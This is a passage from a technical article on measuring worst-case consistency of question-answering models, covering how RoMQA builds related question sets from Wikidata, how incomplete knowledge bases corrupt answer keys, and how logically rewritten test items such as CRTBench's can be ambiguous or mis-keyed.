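# Measuring worst-case consistency of question-answering models across logically related questions

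## What a worst-case score over related questions measures

Testers usually grade a question-answering system by asking it many unconnected questions and reporting the share it gets right. A worst-case score is stricter. The tester groups questions whose right answers depend on one another, scores each group by its weakest answer, and averages the group scores. This is meant to identify systems that do well on single questions but badly on several related questions about the same matter.

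*RoMQA* (Zhong, Shi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with three questions about pianists. Correct answers to "Who was a pianist born in Paris?" include Claude Helffer and Gilbert Amy. Correct answers to "Which pianists born in Paris play Western classical music?" include Lily Maisky and Anne Queffélec. Correct answers to "Who was a Western classical pianist, not born in Paris?" include David Fray, born in Tarbes, and André Watts, born in Nuremberg.

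Each question combines constraints, that is, conditions that an answer must meet or must not meet. Write P for the pianists, B for the people born in Paris and C for the players of Western classical music. The three right answers are then P ∩ B, P ∩ B ∩ C, and P ∩ C with the members of B taken out. Adding a constraint can only remove names, so the second list must lie inside the first: if Queffélec is a classical pianist from Paris, she is a pianist from Paris. The third list must share no name with the first, since nobody was both born in Paris and born elsewhere. One can see all this without knowing a single pianist. (The inclusion does assume complete lists. A system that offers ten examples out of several hundred may leave Queffélec off the first list without contradicting itself.)

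The three questions form a question set, a group of questions whose right answers are linked by shared constraints or logic. Papers also call these sets clusters, bundles, families or suites. Suppose a system's three answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The per-question score, the average of the individually graded answers, is 0.7. The worst-case score is the lowest of the three, 0.4. Over a whole test, it is the average of the lowest scores from all sets. The drop is the per-question score minus the worst-case score, here 0.3. When the grader marks answers only right or wrong, a set scores 1 if every answer in it is right and 0 otherwise, and the worst-case score becomes the all-correct rate, the share of question sets with no wrong answer.

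### Three meanings of "consistency"

Papers tend to call such scores "consistency", which is unfortunate because the word already has several other meanings. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition, and some definitions that contradict each other. Anyone reading a published consistency score has to distinguish at least three meanings.

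Much of the literature calls a model consistent if it gives the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning does not. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) had models fill the blank in sentences such as "Seinfeld originally aired on ..." and "Seinfeld premiered on ...", and counted how often a model gave the same word for two wordings, whether or not the word was correct. A dummy system that always gives the most common answer for each type of fact therefore scores 100% on consistency, with an accuracy of 23.1%. BERT-large, an early language model from Google, was right on 48.1% of the facts in their standard wording and gave matching answers for 61.1% of the pairs of wordings, but it got only 29.5% of the facts right in every wording.

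*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that agreement across paraphrases correlated with higher accuracy among the larger models (0.79) and with lower accuracy among those of up to 15 billion parameters (−0.51). Strong models also repeat their mistakes. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) put finance questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in many variants, most of which kept the same meaning. Agreement across the variants was high for about 60% of the wrong answers, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. By their counts, about 6% of the high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest, so agreement was informative but could not replace an answer key.

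A model's answers to a set of questions are coherent if they could all be true together, whether or not they are. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, use an example to show why one must check the whole set. It has three statements, which are that a train arrives at either 8 or 9, that it does not arrive at 8, and that it does not arrive at 9. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot, so comparing answers pair by pair would miss the inconsistency.

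A tester can check coherence without knowing the right answers, because if two answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses this property. Coherence can also change almost independently of accuracy. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) translated models' answers into logical formulas, used a solver to look for contradictions, and prompted the models to repair them. The share of coherent sets rose from 0.56 to 0.94, while accuracy on single questions changed little.

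The worst-case score measures the remaining and strictest meaning, that the model gets every answer in the set right. If the answer key is sound, a fully correct set is also coherent, because true answers cannot contradict each other, but a coherent set can still contain wrong answers. Suppose a model wrongly treats David Fray as born in Paris. It includes him in its lists of pianists born in Paris and classical pianists born in Paris, and omits him from its list of pianists born elsewhere. The three lists are consistent with each other, but all three are wrong.

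It is instructive to set this mistake beside two others, with a list counting as right only if it matches the answer key exactly.

| The system's mistake | Lists right | Coherent? | Worst-case score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats Fray as born in Paris in all three answers | 0 of 3 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Adds Queffélec to the list of those not born in Paris | 2 of 3 | no | 0 | 0.67 |
| Leaves Watts off the list of those not born in Paris | 2 of 3 | yes | 0 | 0.67 |

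One wrong list brings the worst-case score to 0, so the score is the same in every row. The drop does not identify the contradiction either, since it is just as large when the system only omits Watts and disappears when the system is wrong about Fray throughout. A drop shows that performance is uneven within the sets, but a separate check is needed to tell whether the answers contradict each other.

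*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* reports that GPT-4.1 answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly and reached 46.7% "set-level consistency" on 493 sets of logically linked questions. If a set counts as consistent only when every answer is right, the all-correct rate is 46.7%, which is 36.3 points below the accuracy on individual questions. If a set counts as consistent whenever its answers don't contradict each other, the all-correct rate is at most 46.7%, and the drop is at least 36.3 points.

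The meaning of the score also depends on which questions the tester groups together. In *BrainBench* (2026), consistency is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all ten identical runs. *The Wording Effect* (2026) uses "worst-case accuracy" for being right under every rewording of a problem. On GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, the models GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4 fall from above 93% to below 40% by that measure. Both measures require every answer to be right, but each group contains only one question, repeated or reworded, so a system can pass by repeating one correct answer. It cannot do this with the questions about the pianists, because the right answer changes with each question.

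### What an average hides

Two systems can have the same per-question score but very different all-correct rates. If 500 questions come in 100 sets of five, a system that gets every question wrong in 20 sets and every question right in the other 80 has a per-question score of 80%. Its all-correct rate is also 80%, so there is no drop between the two. A system that makes exactly one error in every set also has a per-question score of 80%, but its all-correct rate is 0%.

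Real systems fall between these extremes, and Johnson and Marasović (2023) use toy cases in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* to show how loosely the two scores are connected. If ten questions are grouped into five pairs, a model with four right answers can complete two pairs. A model with seven right answers can also complete only two, if its other three right answers are spread across the remaining three pairs. Its accuracy is 30 points higher, but its all-correct rate is the same. A model with eight right answers completes three pairs if its two errors fall in different pairs, and four if they fall in the same one.

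Which pattern is worse depends on the use. Someone who asks a single question has the same chance of a wrong answer from either of the two imaginary systems. But a user might work through a topic by listing the pianists of Paris, narrowing the list to the classical ones, and then looking for the classical pianists born elsewhere. The system whose errors are spread out will give this kind of user a wrong answer every time. Errors gathered in a few sets are also easier to work around, if users can find out which subjects to avoid.

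### Where the measure comes from

In *What Does My QA Model Know?*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2019) scored questions in groups partly to see whether errors were concentrated in a few places or widespread. They generated multiple-choice questions from WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, and grouped them by concept. The set for "trousers", for instance, tests whether a model knows that trousers are a garment, a kind of clothing, a commodity and a consumer good. A model passed a concept only if it answered every question about it correctly. They called this score strict cluster accuracy and credited it to earlier work on questions about images.

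The best model was RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, further trained on school science questions and then on a small sample of the new ones. On questions about definitions, it was right 89.0% of the time and answered every question correctly for 75.0% of the concepts. On questions that ask for a more specific kind of something (a crash landing is a kind of arrival), its accuracy was about eight points lower, at 81.2%, but the share of concepts with no errors was about 38 points lower, at 36.7%.

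Richardson and Sabharwal themselves called this a crude look. Larger sets are harder to get entirely right. A program also wrote the questions, so some sets may contain a faulty one that no model could be expected to answer correctly. Set size matters most in comparisons with their other tests, where sets averaged five or six questions. The two tests just compared averaged 10 and 11 questions per set, so size can explain little of the gap in scores.

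In 2020, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues built contrast sets by asking experts to make small edits to existing test questions, usually ones that change the right answer (*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*). In a typical pair quoted by Johnson and Marasović, one question is which of two plant genera, Marsilea or Brabejum, has more species, and the other is which has fewer. A model that has only learned to associate "Marsilea" with "more" will get one of the two wrong. Gardner and colleagues counted a set as passed only if the model answered the original question and all its edited versions correctly. On BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 86.1% on the original test passed 59.0% of the sets.

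Only part of that fall is a drop in the sense used here, because the edited questions were harder for the model even when scored one at a time, at 71.1%. They were not necessarily harder for people. When the researchers tested themselves on four of the ten datasets, their scores fell by only 0.4 points on edited film reviews, but by 6.8 points on a reading test called Quoref.

RoMQA, the source of the pianist example, introduced the minimum score. Its questions vary the constraints, including negative ones such as "not born in Paris", and ask for lists, with a median of 11 right answers and a mean of about 109. All-or-nothing marking suits multiple choice, but it is harsh on lists because a system that finds ten of eleven pianists gets no credit. Zhong and colleagues therefore gave each list partial credit and took the lowest score in each set of related questions.

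### Answering from passages and answering from memory

A low worst-case score can have different causes in retrieval-based systems and in language models that answer from memory. A retrieval-based system first fetches text passages, for example from an encyclopedia, and then answers from them. If it finds the sentence about Fray's birth in Tarbes for one question but misses it for the next, the fault is in the fetching. To separate fetching errors from reading errors, testers can replace the fetched passages with gold evidence, meaning passages known to support the right answer. A language model that answers from memory relies on what it learned in training. If it places Fray in Tarbes for one question and in Paris for another, the fault is in the model or in its reading of the question.

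The boundary is less clear now that chat products can search the web. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tested models repeatedly on the same multiple-choice questions, with search on and off, and counted how often the chosen answer changed. On BBQ, a test of social bias, inconsistency through the API was 13.1% without search and 19.2% with it. On SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, inconsistency in the chat interface was 12.3% without search and 8.4% with it. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons, so these figures do not settle whether search makes answers more consistent. They are still reason enough to record, next to any worst-case score, whether the model could search.

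## Building question sets from a knowledge base

RoMQA's questions began as entries in a database. Zhong and colleagues turned single facts into constraints, grouped the constraints, combined them into logical queries, and then paid people to put the queries into English. Because the queries are written first, a computer can look up the answers to all of them. The answer key therefore takes little work to produce, and the logical relations between the questions in a set hold exactly. However, gaps in the database cause errors in the answer key.

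### From facts to queries

The facts come from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain. It stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as Gilbert Amy, occupation, pianist. Removing the subject or object leaves a constraint, such as "has the occupation pianist", which a great many people meet, or "is an occupation of Gilbert Amy". Zhong and colleagues used T-REx, a 2018 collection that matches sentences to Wikidata triples. These sentences supply the gold evidence and ensure that a retrieval-based system has some text for working out the answers.

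Two constraints go into the same group if at least two entities (people, places or things) meet both. "Pianist" and "born in Paris" belong together because Amy and Claude Helffer meet both. A single shared entity could be a coincidence. For example, one pianist who also competed as a diver would link questions about pianos to questions about diving. Groups also need at least three constraints, because smaller ones yield too few different questions. Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 groups for training and 15,000 for evaluation.

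A few very common relations, such as country and citizenship, would fill most of the groups if nothing held them back. Write p for the share of triples that use a given relation, and a for the average share across all relations. The procedure removes a constraint with probability

1 − √min(1, a/p).

The removal probability is 0 for a relation at or below the average frequency, so its constraints always stay. It is 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5 for a relation four times as frequent as the average, and 1 − √(1/16) = 0.75 for one 16 times as frequent. A quarter of the latter's constraints remain, which leaves that relation about four times as frequent as an average one. Zhong and colleagues then drew up to ten of the remaining constraints for each group, again favouring rare relations. This widens the range of topics, but an average score over RoMQA therefore does not reflect what people usually ask about.

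The program draws up to five queries from each group. Every query starts as a copy of the group's constraints. The program removes each constraint with probability 0.1 and negates it with probability 0.1, so that the questions in a set differ and some exclude what others ask for. It deletes redundant constraints, such as "born in the US" in a question about American presidents, and keeps at most four of the rest, chosen at random. The rate of negation is low because early trials with many negations produced unnatural questions. A query with two constraints has about a one-in-five chance of containing a negation (1 − 0.9² = 0.19), and a query with four has about a one-in-three chance (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34).

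Finally, Zhong and colleagues discarded queries with 5,000 or more answers as too general. This rule also removes negations that have no positive condition to limit the answers. *Which bird does not have wings* (2026), which builds negative questions over the same kind of database, gives the example "who did not write Harry Potter?", for which almost everyone who has ever lived is a correct answer.

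### From queries to English

A crowdworker who writes a question sees the constraints as true and false statements in random order, with Wikidata's descriptions and alternative names. The worker also sees a few of the answers, which show whether the query is about people, races or ships. The worker is asked to write a natural request that covers every statement, including the negative ones, without copying their order or exact words. Zhong and colleagues paid at least $15 an hour and inspected ten questions from each worker in every batch of 500. If two or more were wrong, they sent that worker's questions in the batch back for rewriting.

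Two other workers then compared each question with its query. A question stayed only if both agreed that it matched, which removed 11% of the questions. Sets left with fewer than three questions were also discarded.

Agreement does not guarantee that the English question means exactly what the query means. In the instructions, one query returns races in which Damon Hill had pole position, excluding the 1993 season, and the example question for it is "Which race outside of 1993 did Damon Hill start in the first row?" The front row of a Formula One grid has two cars, and only one of them is on pole. A system that names a race Hill started from second place answers the English question correctly, but the query does not return that race.

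The finished dataset has about 11,000 training questions, 7,000 development questions and 11,000 test questions. Most questions have two positive constraints and at most one negative constraint. To test whether the questions sound natural, Zhong and colleagues sampled 1,000 from each of four datasets. Crowdworkers saw one question from each dataset in random order, and rated how likely they were to ask it themselves and how likely someone else was to ask it. Three workers rated each question. On average, they rated RoMQA questions as significantly more natural than those in HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions, two older collections of multi-step questions. In the paper's discussion of the ratings, this claim covers only those two datasets, but a table caption makes it about the other datasets in general, which include *QAMPARI* (2022), a collection of list questions by Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues.

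RoMQA has two settings. In the closed setting, the system receives 100 candidate entities and must pick those that answer the question. Wrong candidates may meet some of the constraints, so the candidates for a question about classical pianists from Paris may include a jazz pianist from Paris. In the open setting, the system receives no candidates and must find the answers among about 2.9 million entities. The open setting is closer to ordinary use, but the closed setting makes it practical to expect a complete list.

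The limits on set size are unclear because the paper gives two versions. In the main text, each group yields up to five queries and sets with two or fewer questions are excluded, so a set has three to five questions. In the appendix, sets of three or fewer are excluded and sets of seven or more are to be avoided, which would mean four to six. The limit on constraints per question is four in the main text and seven in the appendix. The charts of finished questions stop at four constraints. Another chart, headed "Cluster sizes", runs from three to seven, but its caption is about constraints per group. The appendix may have confused questions with constraints.

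The size of the training data helps to decide between the two versions. For one experiment, Zhong and colleagues took one question from each training set, which gave them 2,695 questions. The training data has about 11,000 questions in total, so the average is about 4.1 per set. That is plausible if sets have three to five questions, but if they have four to six, nearly all must have exactly four. The main text is therefore more likely to be right. Counting the questions in each released training and development set would settle the matter for those parts of the data, and is worth doing before computing a worst-case score.

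### How the answer key fails

The two verifiers compared the English with the query. The answers come straight from Wikidata, and the paper describes no similar check of them. Zhong and colleagues list missing and outdated facts among the dataset's limitations.

Incompleteness does the most harm when a constraint is negative. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout et al., 2023) describes two ways to interpret a missing entry. The closed-world assumption treats it as false, and the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. Neither gives a usable answer key for a question such as which Nobel Peace Prize winners are not US citizens. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer includes any American winner whose citizenship nobody has entered. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is empty, because any winner might have a US citizenship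 that the database lacks. RoMQA uses the closed-world assumption. To find classical pianists who were not born in Paris, it takes all classical pianists and removes those with Paris as their recorded birthplace, which keeps every pianist without a recorded birthplace.

Missing birthplaces are common in Wikidata. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, counted 6.5 million people in Wikidata on August 6, 2026, and found no birthplace for 63.9% of them. The figure for pianists who could appear in RoMQA may well be lower, since T-REx has to contain text about them. Coverage also varies widely by relation. *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026) reports that, of 4,325 speakers, about 98–100% have entries for basic facts such as date of birth, occupation and party, but only about 24% have one for where they were educated.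 A question asking for speakers "not educated at Heidelberg" would therefore accept about three-quarters of them because Wikidata doesn't list where they were educated.

One missing entry in a knowledge base can affect a whole question set. Suppose Wikidata lists an invented person, Claire Morel, as a classical pianist but has no birthplace for her, while an encyclopedia article gives her birthplace as Paris. Suppose also that the data has no other gaps, and that a system reads the article and answers all three questions perfectly. The score is set F1, which is twice the number of items shared by the answer and the key, divided by the combined length of the two lists.

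| Question | Right answers | Answer key | Set F1 of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pianists born in Paris | 10, with Morel | 9, without Morel | 18/19 = 0.95 |
| Classical pianists born in Paris | 5, with Morel | 4, without Morel | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Classical pianists not born in Paris | 9, without Morel | 10, with Morel | 18/19 = 0.95 |

The system loses credit for correctly naming Morel in its first two answers and for correctly leaving her out of the third. Its per-question score is 0.93 and its worst-case score is 0.89, a drop of 0.04 even though it made no errors. If only exact matches counted, it would score zero on all three questions. The loss is largest for the shortest list. If a question has two right answers and the key omits one, a perfect answer scores only 0.67. Questions with more constraints tend to have shorter lists, so errors in the key lower scores most on the questions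 most likely to set the minimum.

Comparing the three answer keys would not expose the problem, because they all come from the same database. They are consistent but wrong, like the answers of the system that said David Fray was Parisian. A system with the same gap as Wikidata gets full marks. The closed setting does not help either, because someone who meets two of the three constraints according to Wikidata is the kind of candidate a tester offers as a plausible wrong answer.

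Birthplace at least has a good remedy, because a person has only one. If the database gives a birthplace, nothing is missing. Razniewski and colleagues use the term partial completeness assumption for the general rule that if the database has at least one entry for a subject and relation, it is assumed to have all of them. A query for pianists not born in Paris should then require a recorded birthplace outside Paris, which removes Morel from the third key. She is still missing from the other two. The query must also count the 14th arrondissement as part of Paris, in case an editor has entered the district instead of the city.

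The rule is less safe for relations with several values. In the survey's example, the database lists Marie Curie's Polish citizenship but omits her Russian and French citizenship. A query for physicists without French citizenship would wrongly include her, even though the database has an entry for her citizenship. When researchers compared such rules with facts established by crowdworkers, the partial completeness assumption worked very well for birthplace, nationality and gender. Marriages remained hard to predict even with several clues combined.

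Facts also go out of date. One RoMQA question asks for linebackers who were on the Chicago Bears but did not play for the Carolina Panthers. If one of these players joins the Panthers after the date of the data, a system with current knowledge will leave him out, and his absence will count as an omission under the old key. Spelling can also cause false errors, because Zhong and colleagues expect each answer to match Wikidata's standard label. The paper's illustration lists Lily Maisky as "Lily Musky" among the answers. If that spelling also got into the key, a system that copies her name correctly from the text will fail to match it.

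### Building such a set now

Someone building question sets today should start from a fresh copy of Wikidata, record its date, and give retrieval-based systems text from the same time. *RVR* (2026), a method for finding complete lists of answers, still searches a copy of Wikipedia from August 2021, which is reasonable for its tests on QAMPARI because that dataset's evidence comes from a copy of the same date. But a language model that answers from memory or the live web isn't tied to that date, so scoring it against an old answer key will count some of its up-to-date answers as wrong.

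Storing the query with each question is useful because anyone can then run it again on newer data. *QAWiki* (Moya Loustaunau and Hogan) includes queries for 518 of its 526 handwritten questions. The RoMQA release includes scripts that rebuild the dataset from the annotations, Wikidata and T-REx, because Meta, where some of the researchers worked, could not host copies of Wikidata for legal reasons. Two teams that rebuild it from different copies of Wikidata will have different answer keys, so they should not compare their scores.

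Another option is to choose only topics that have a complete list. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) started from 1,183 such lists, for example the 88 constellations that astronomers officially recognise, and left out disputed subjects. Each list produced about four multiple-choice questions. Negation is much safer with a complete list because the items that lack a property can be counted, provided that the property is well documented. However, this approach covers a narrower range of subjects and includes few of the open-ended requests that people make about pianists or films.

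Whether people or models should write the questions depends on what the test is for. In *MONACO*, Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) asked crowdworkers to write questions that would interest a particular kind of person, such as a history professor or an amateur chef. Judges found these questions much more natural than those in machine-generated datasets. But the method does not link the questions to one another. Only 1,315 of the 1,851 questions remained after all the later steps.

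In question sets built from a knowledge base, the query fixes each question's meaning, so the writer only has to word it well. A model can do most of this work. For KnowledgeBerg, GPT-4o drafted the questions, two people judged each one independently, and a further step resolved their disagreements. For *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (Walter and Bast, 2026), an AI agent repaired queries that real users had sent to Wikidata, checked them against the database and wrote 335,000 matching questions. Using real queries keeps the subjects close to what users look for. But a check against Wikidata cannot detect what Wikidata lacks, so at this scale people still need to examine a sample of the answer key. For *DRBENCHER* (2026), which also draws on Wikidata, two experts judged each question using the database steps and the relevant Wikipedia articles.

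Checking the listed answers is easier than finding the missing ones. Amouyal and colleagues had workers compare 30,259 answers in QAMPARI with Wikipedia, and 96.6% were correct. This check could not find right answers missing from the list, so for some of the questions they also had people look for additional ones. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) describes another way to find missing answers. After noticing many faults in an existing key, the researchers pooled its answers with those of every system they were testing, and judged each by hand as a match, no match or debatable. The pool includes right answers that the key lacked if at least one system found them. Debatable answers are best left out of the scoring, because one disputed name could otherwise decide the score of a whole set.

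Having two people write the list independently doesn't by itself keep right answers from being left out. MONACO accepted two workers' lists if they overlapped enough, and its answer key kept only the names on both. If one worker finds ten right names and the other finds only eight of them, the lists can be accepted even though the key will be missing two right answers.

Question sets also need a more accurate answer key than single questions do. *ListQA* (2026), a collection of list questions written by people, had a second person check every answer and discarded 10% of the material. A later audit of 481 questions against their source tables found errors in 1.7%. That rate is good for single questions, but if such errors were spread randomly across sets of five, about 8% of the sets would contain at least one (1 − 0.983⁵), and a perfect system could be marked entirely correct on at most 92%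 of the sets.

Negated questions are worth including because language models tend to ignore "not", according to earlier findings cited in *Which bird does not have wings*. A model that did so would answer a question about pianists not born in Paris by listing pianists who were. Random negation at RoMQA's rate leaves some sets with several negated questions and others with none, so part of the difference between two sets' scores may be due to chance. Including one negated question per set, on a relation that the knowledge base covers well, avoids this. If a model words the questions, it needs firm limits, such as those in the prompt from *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025), which requires exactly one negation word and a finite, verifiable answer.

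All sets should have the same number of questions, because a larger set has more chances to contain a bad answer. Some questions will fail verification, so the builder needs to draft extras. If 11% fail, as in RoMQA, and failures are independent, drafting five questions per set will leave at least four in about 90% of sets, and drafting six will do so in about 98%. If more than four pass, the builder should choose four at random, since picking the best-sounding ones could make the sets easier.

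Reusing RoMQA itself takes less work, but it has been public since 2022, and models may have seen its downloadable training and development answers in training. The test answers are safer, because Zhong and colleagues withheld them and graded submissions on a server, at most once a month for each group. Even so, anyone can approximate many of them by querying Wikidata. Published RoMQA scores also need checking, because some evaluations don't keep the sets together. *LongRecall* (2025), for example, took one random question from each set to avoid redundancy, so its results contain no worst-case score. To see whether exposure matters for a particular model, a tester can build new sets by the same method, keep them private, and compare the drop on the old and new sets. The new sets should match the old in set size, number of constraints and length of answer lists. Otherwise, a difference in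 difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of training.

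## Building question sets by logical rules and small edits

A tester without a suitable database can build question sets from existing questions or from logic alone. People can make small edits to a question, a program can rewrite it by a logical rule, or a search can find related questions in an existing collection. A program can also generate statements and compute which can be true together. Human edits tend to give the most natural wording, and generated statements can give the most certain answers.

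### Small edits by people

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, had crowdworkers edit questions from BoolQ, where each yes-or-no question comes with a passage that answers it. They call the method natural perturbation. A worker saw the question, the passage and the answer, and changed the question so that the answer flipped, adding or removing at most four terms. According to one of the passages, Guinness no longer lists Yonge Street as the world's longest street and has not chosen a replacement. A set on that passage might be:

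- Does Guinness list Yonge Street as the longest street in the world? (No)
- Did Guinness ever list Yonge Street as the longest street in the world? (Yes)
- Does Guinness list any street as the longest street in the world? (No)

A "yes" to the question about Yonge Street today would logically require a "yes" to the other two. But the method doesn't guarantee such a link, because two edited questions may be about unrelated sentences of the passage. The tester can still compute an all-correct rate, but must work out by hand which combinations of answers are contradictory.

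Khashabi and colleagues collected new answers to the edited questions in two rounds. Three workers first answered each question with "yes", "no" or "cannot be inferred" while seeing all the versions together. Workers then answered each version on its own, since a question can be clear beside its original and unclear without it. The researchers dropped questions on which the workers disagreed. This left 17,000 questions from about 4,000 originals, at $0.20 per edited question. They guess that a new question typically costs about $0.60, so a set of one new question and three edited ones would cost 0.60 + 3 × 0.20 = $1.20, half the price of four new questions.

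These questions were made for training, and a tester should leave out one of the steps used to make them. Workers kept editing until RoBERTa, already trained on BoolQ, had low confidence in the right answer, which makes the edited questions harder than the originals for one particular kind of model. The model's accuracy fell by 15% on the edited questions, which were no harder for people, but this filter may explain part of the fall.

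Another way to build a question set is to edit the passage and keep the question. *CONDAQA* (2022), a reading test about negation, groups the answers to the same question across an original passage and three edited versions. One edit paraphrases the negation, one changes what it applies to, and one removes it. This method only works when the model answers from a supplied passage rather than from memory.

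Editors should record the type of each change they make. The people who edited DROP, another reading test, did not. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) reports that one of its authors later tried to sort those edits by type but could not reliably identify the ones that invert a question's meaning, for instance by changing "shortest" to "longest".

### Rewriting by rule

A logical rule gives both the new question and its right answer. These are the most common rewrites, with ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if ... then".

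| Rewrite | Original | Rewritten | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: P to ¬P | The ground is wet. | The ground is not wet. | Yes and no change places |
| Double negation: P to ¬¬P | The ground is wet. | It is false that the ground is not wet. | Same |
| Contrapositive: P → Q to ¬Q → ¬P | If it rains, the ground is wet. | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining. | Same |
| De Morgan: ¬(P ∧ Q) to ¬P ∨ ¬Q | It is not both rainy and cold. | It is not rainy or it is not cold. | Same |
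| De Morgan: ¬(P ∨ Q) to ¬P ∧ ¬Q | It is false that it is rainy or cold. | It is not rainy and it is not cold. | Same |
| Quantifier change: "not all" to "some not" | Not all pianists are French. | Some pianist is not French. | Same |

If the right answer is "cannot be determined", it stays the same under all of these rewrites.

The contrapositive is easy to confuse with the converse, "If the ground is wet, it is raining". The original sentence, "If it is raining, the ground is wet", and its contrapositive are both false only when it rains and the ground stays dry. The converse is false when the ground is wet but it is not raining. A builder who swaps the two halves of a conditional without negating them therefore produces a wrong answer key. Sets can also include a conclusion that follows from several statements together. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* reports that models sometimes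 accept each step of a chain but reject the conclusion.

### CRTBench, item by item

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) presents CRTBench, a test built from such rules. It has 1,750 questions in 350 sets, with 50 sets for each of seven categories of reasoning. Each set has a base question and four rewrites. Two of the rewrites are always a double negation and a "negation flip", which is meant to reverse the answer. The other two depend on the category. Models must reply "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined".

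In one set, all five questions include the fact "It is raining":

| Version | Rule given | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | If it is raining, the ground is wet. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | As in the base | Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet? | Yes |
| Negation flip | As in the base | Is the ground not wet? | No |
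| Passive | As in the base | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

The contrapositive is sound, and it tests reasoning because the model has to work back from the rain to the wet ground. The negation flip is ambiguous in English. Someone who knows that the ground is wet may answer "No", meaning that "the ground is not wet" is false, or "Yes", because people often use "Is it not wet?" like "Isn't it wet?", to seek agreement. Someone who believes that the ground is dry may also answer "No", meaning "No, it isn't wet", and would be marked correct despite being wrong about the ground.

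The double negation has the same weakness. English speakers usually use "Is it not the case that ...?" to seek agreement with whatever follows, here that the ground is not wet. A model that reads the question this way and knows that the ground is wet will answer "No" and be marked wrong. A wrong answer may therefore reflect ordinary English usage rather than a failure of logic. "True or false: the ground is not wet" and "True or false: it is false that the ground is not wet" both avoid the problem.

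The "passive" version is meant to change only the wording of the sentence, but "made wet" adds a cause. Under the rule, the ground is wet whenever it rains, and the rain need not be what wets it. Most readers will still answer "Yes", but they are relying on what they know about rain.

Other sets have looser rewrites. One set starts from the question "Is it true that cats are mammals?" Its "contrapositive" asks whether someone who claimed the opposite would be incorrect, but the true contrapositive is that anything that is not a mammal is not a cat. Its "passive" version asks whether the statement is accurate "based on established facts". Both are just paraphrases with the same right answer as the original, so a failure on them doesn't show that a model has trouble with contrapositives or the passive voice. The set also has a triple negation, apparently in place of the ordinary negation flip.

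A third set gives the rule that every dog is a mammal and the fact that a certain animal is a mammal. The base question is "Is this animal necessarily a dog?", and the negation flip is "Can we rule out that this animal is a dog?" The right answer to both is "No", because the animal may or may not be a dog. The second question is not the negation of the first, so a program that exchanged "Yes" and "No" would produce a wrong answer key. The right answer to all five versions is "No", so a model that always answers "No" would pass the whole set. Each set needs at least one question whose right answer differs from the others.

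These differences matter because Gu and Chen use the results to say which operation causes failures. The double negation is in the question in the set about rain, but in the rule in the set about dogs. Gu and Chen also planned for 300 sets to have a contrapositive and 50 to have a quantifier change, but they report 290 and 60.

### Does the class have members?

The correct answer to a quantifier question can depend on the choice between traditional and modern logic. Traditional logic takes "All unicorns are mammals" to imply that unicorns exist, so it follows that some unicorns are mammals. In modern logic the sentence is true even if there are no unicorns, so the conclusion does not follow. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) uses this example to explain the difference.

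An answer key and the software that checks it can follow different conventions. In a contest on syllogisms, the key followed the traditional convention, but Prover9, a program that searches for proofs, follows the modern one. The entry described in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) solved this by automatically adding the missing "some" statements before running the prover.

Gu and Chen's paper includes no example of a quantifier question, so it is unclear which convention CRTBench follows. Some indirect evidence comes from GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, which answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions. The key counts all of these answers as wrong, and Gu and Chen attribute them to excessive caution. But if a question asks whether "some" follows from "all" without stating that the class has members, "Cannot be determined" is the right answer in modern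 logic.

The model answered "Cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions, 26 of the negation flips and 26 of the quantifier changes. Those counts would fit an answer key that assumes, in about half of the question sets, that the things described exist. However, such a key makes it hard to explain why the contrapositive versions account for only about five of the 119 "Cannot be determined" answers. Running the sets again with an added sentence such as "There is at least one unicorn" would test the explanation. If the model then stops answering "Cannot be determined", the key depended on an unstated assumption.

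### Finding sets in an existing collection

Song and colleagues found their question sets in WIQA, a collection of questions about how a change would affect a process described in a paragraph. Earlier researchers had added versions with words replaced by their opposites, such as "more" by "less". Song and colleagues grouped questions that shared a paragraph and differed by at most two words. They kept only questions whose right answer was "more" or "less", and only groups of two or more. One group asks how the amount of water on the ground affects the water cycle:

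| Water on the ground | Effect asked about | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
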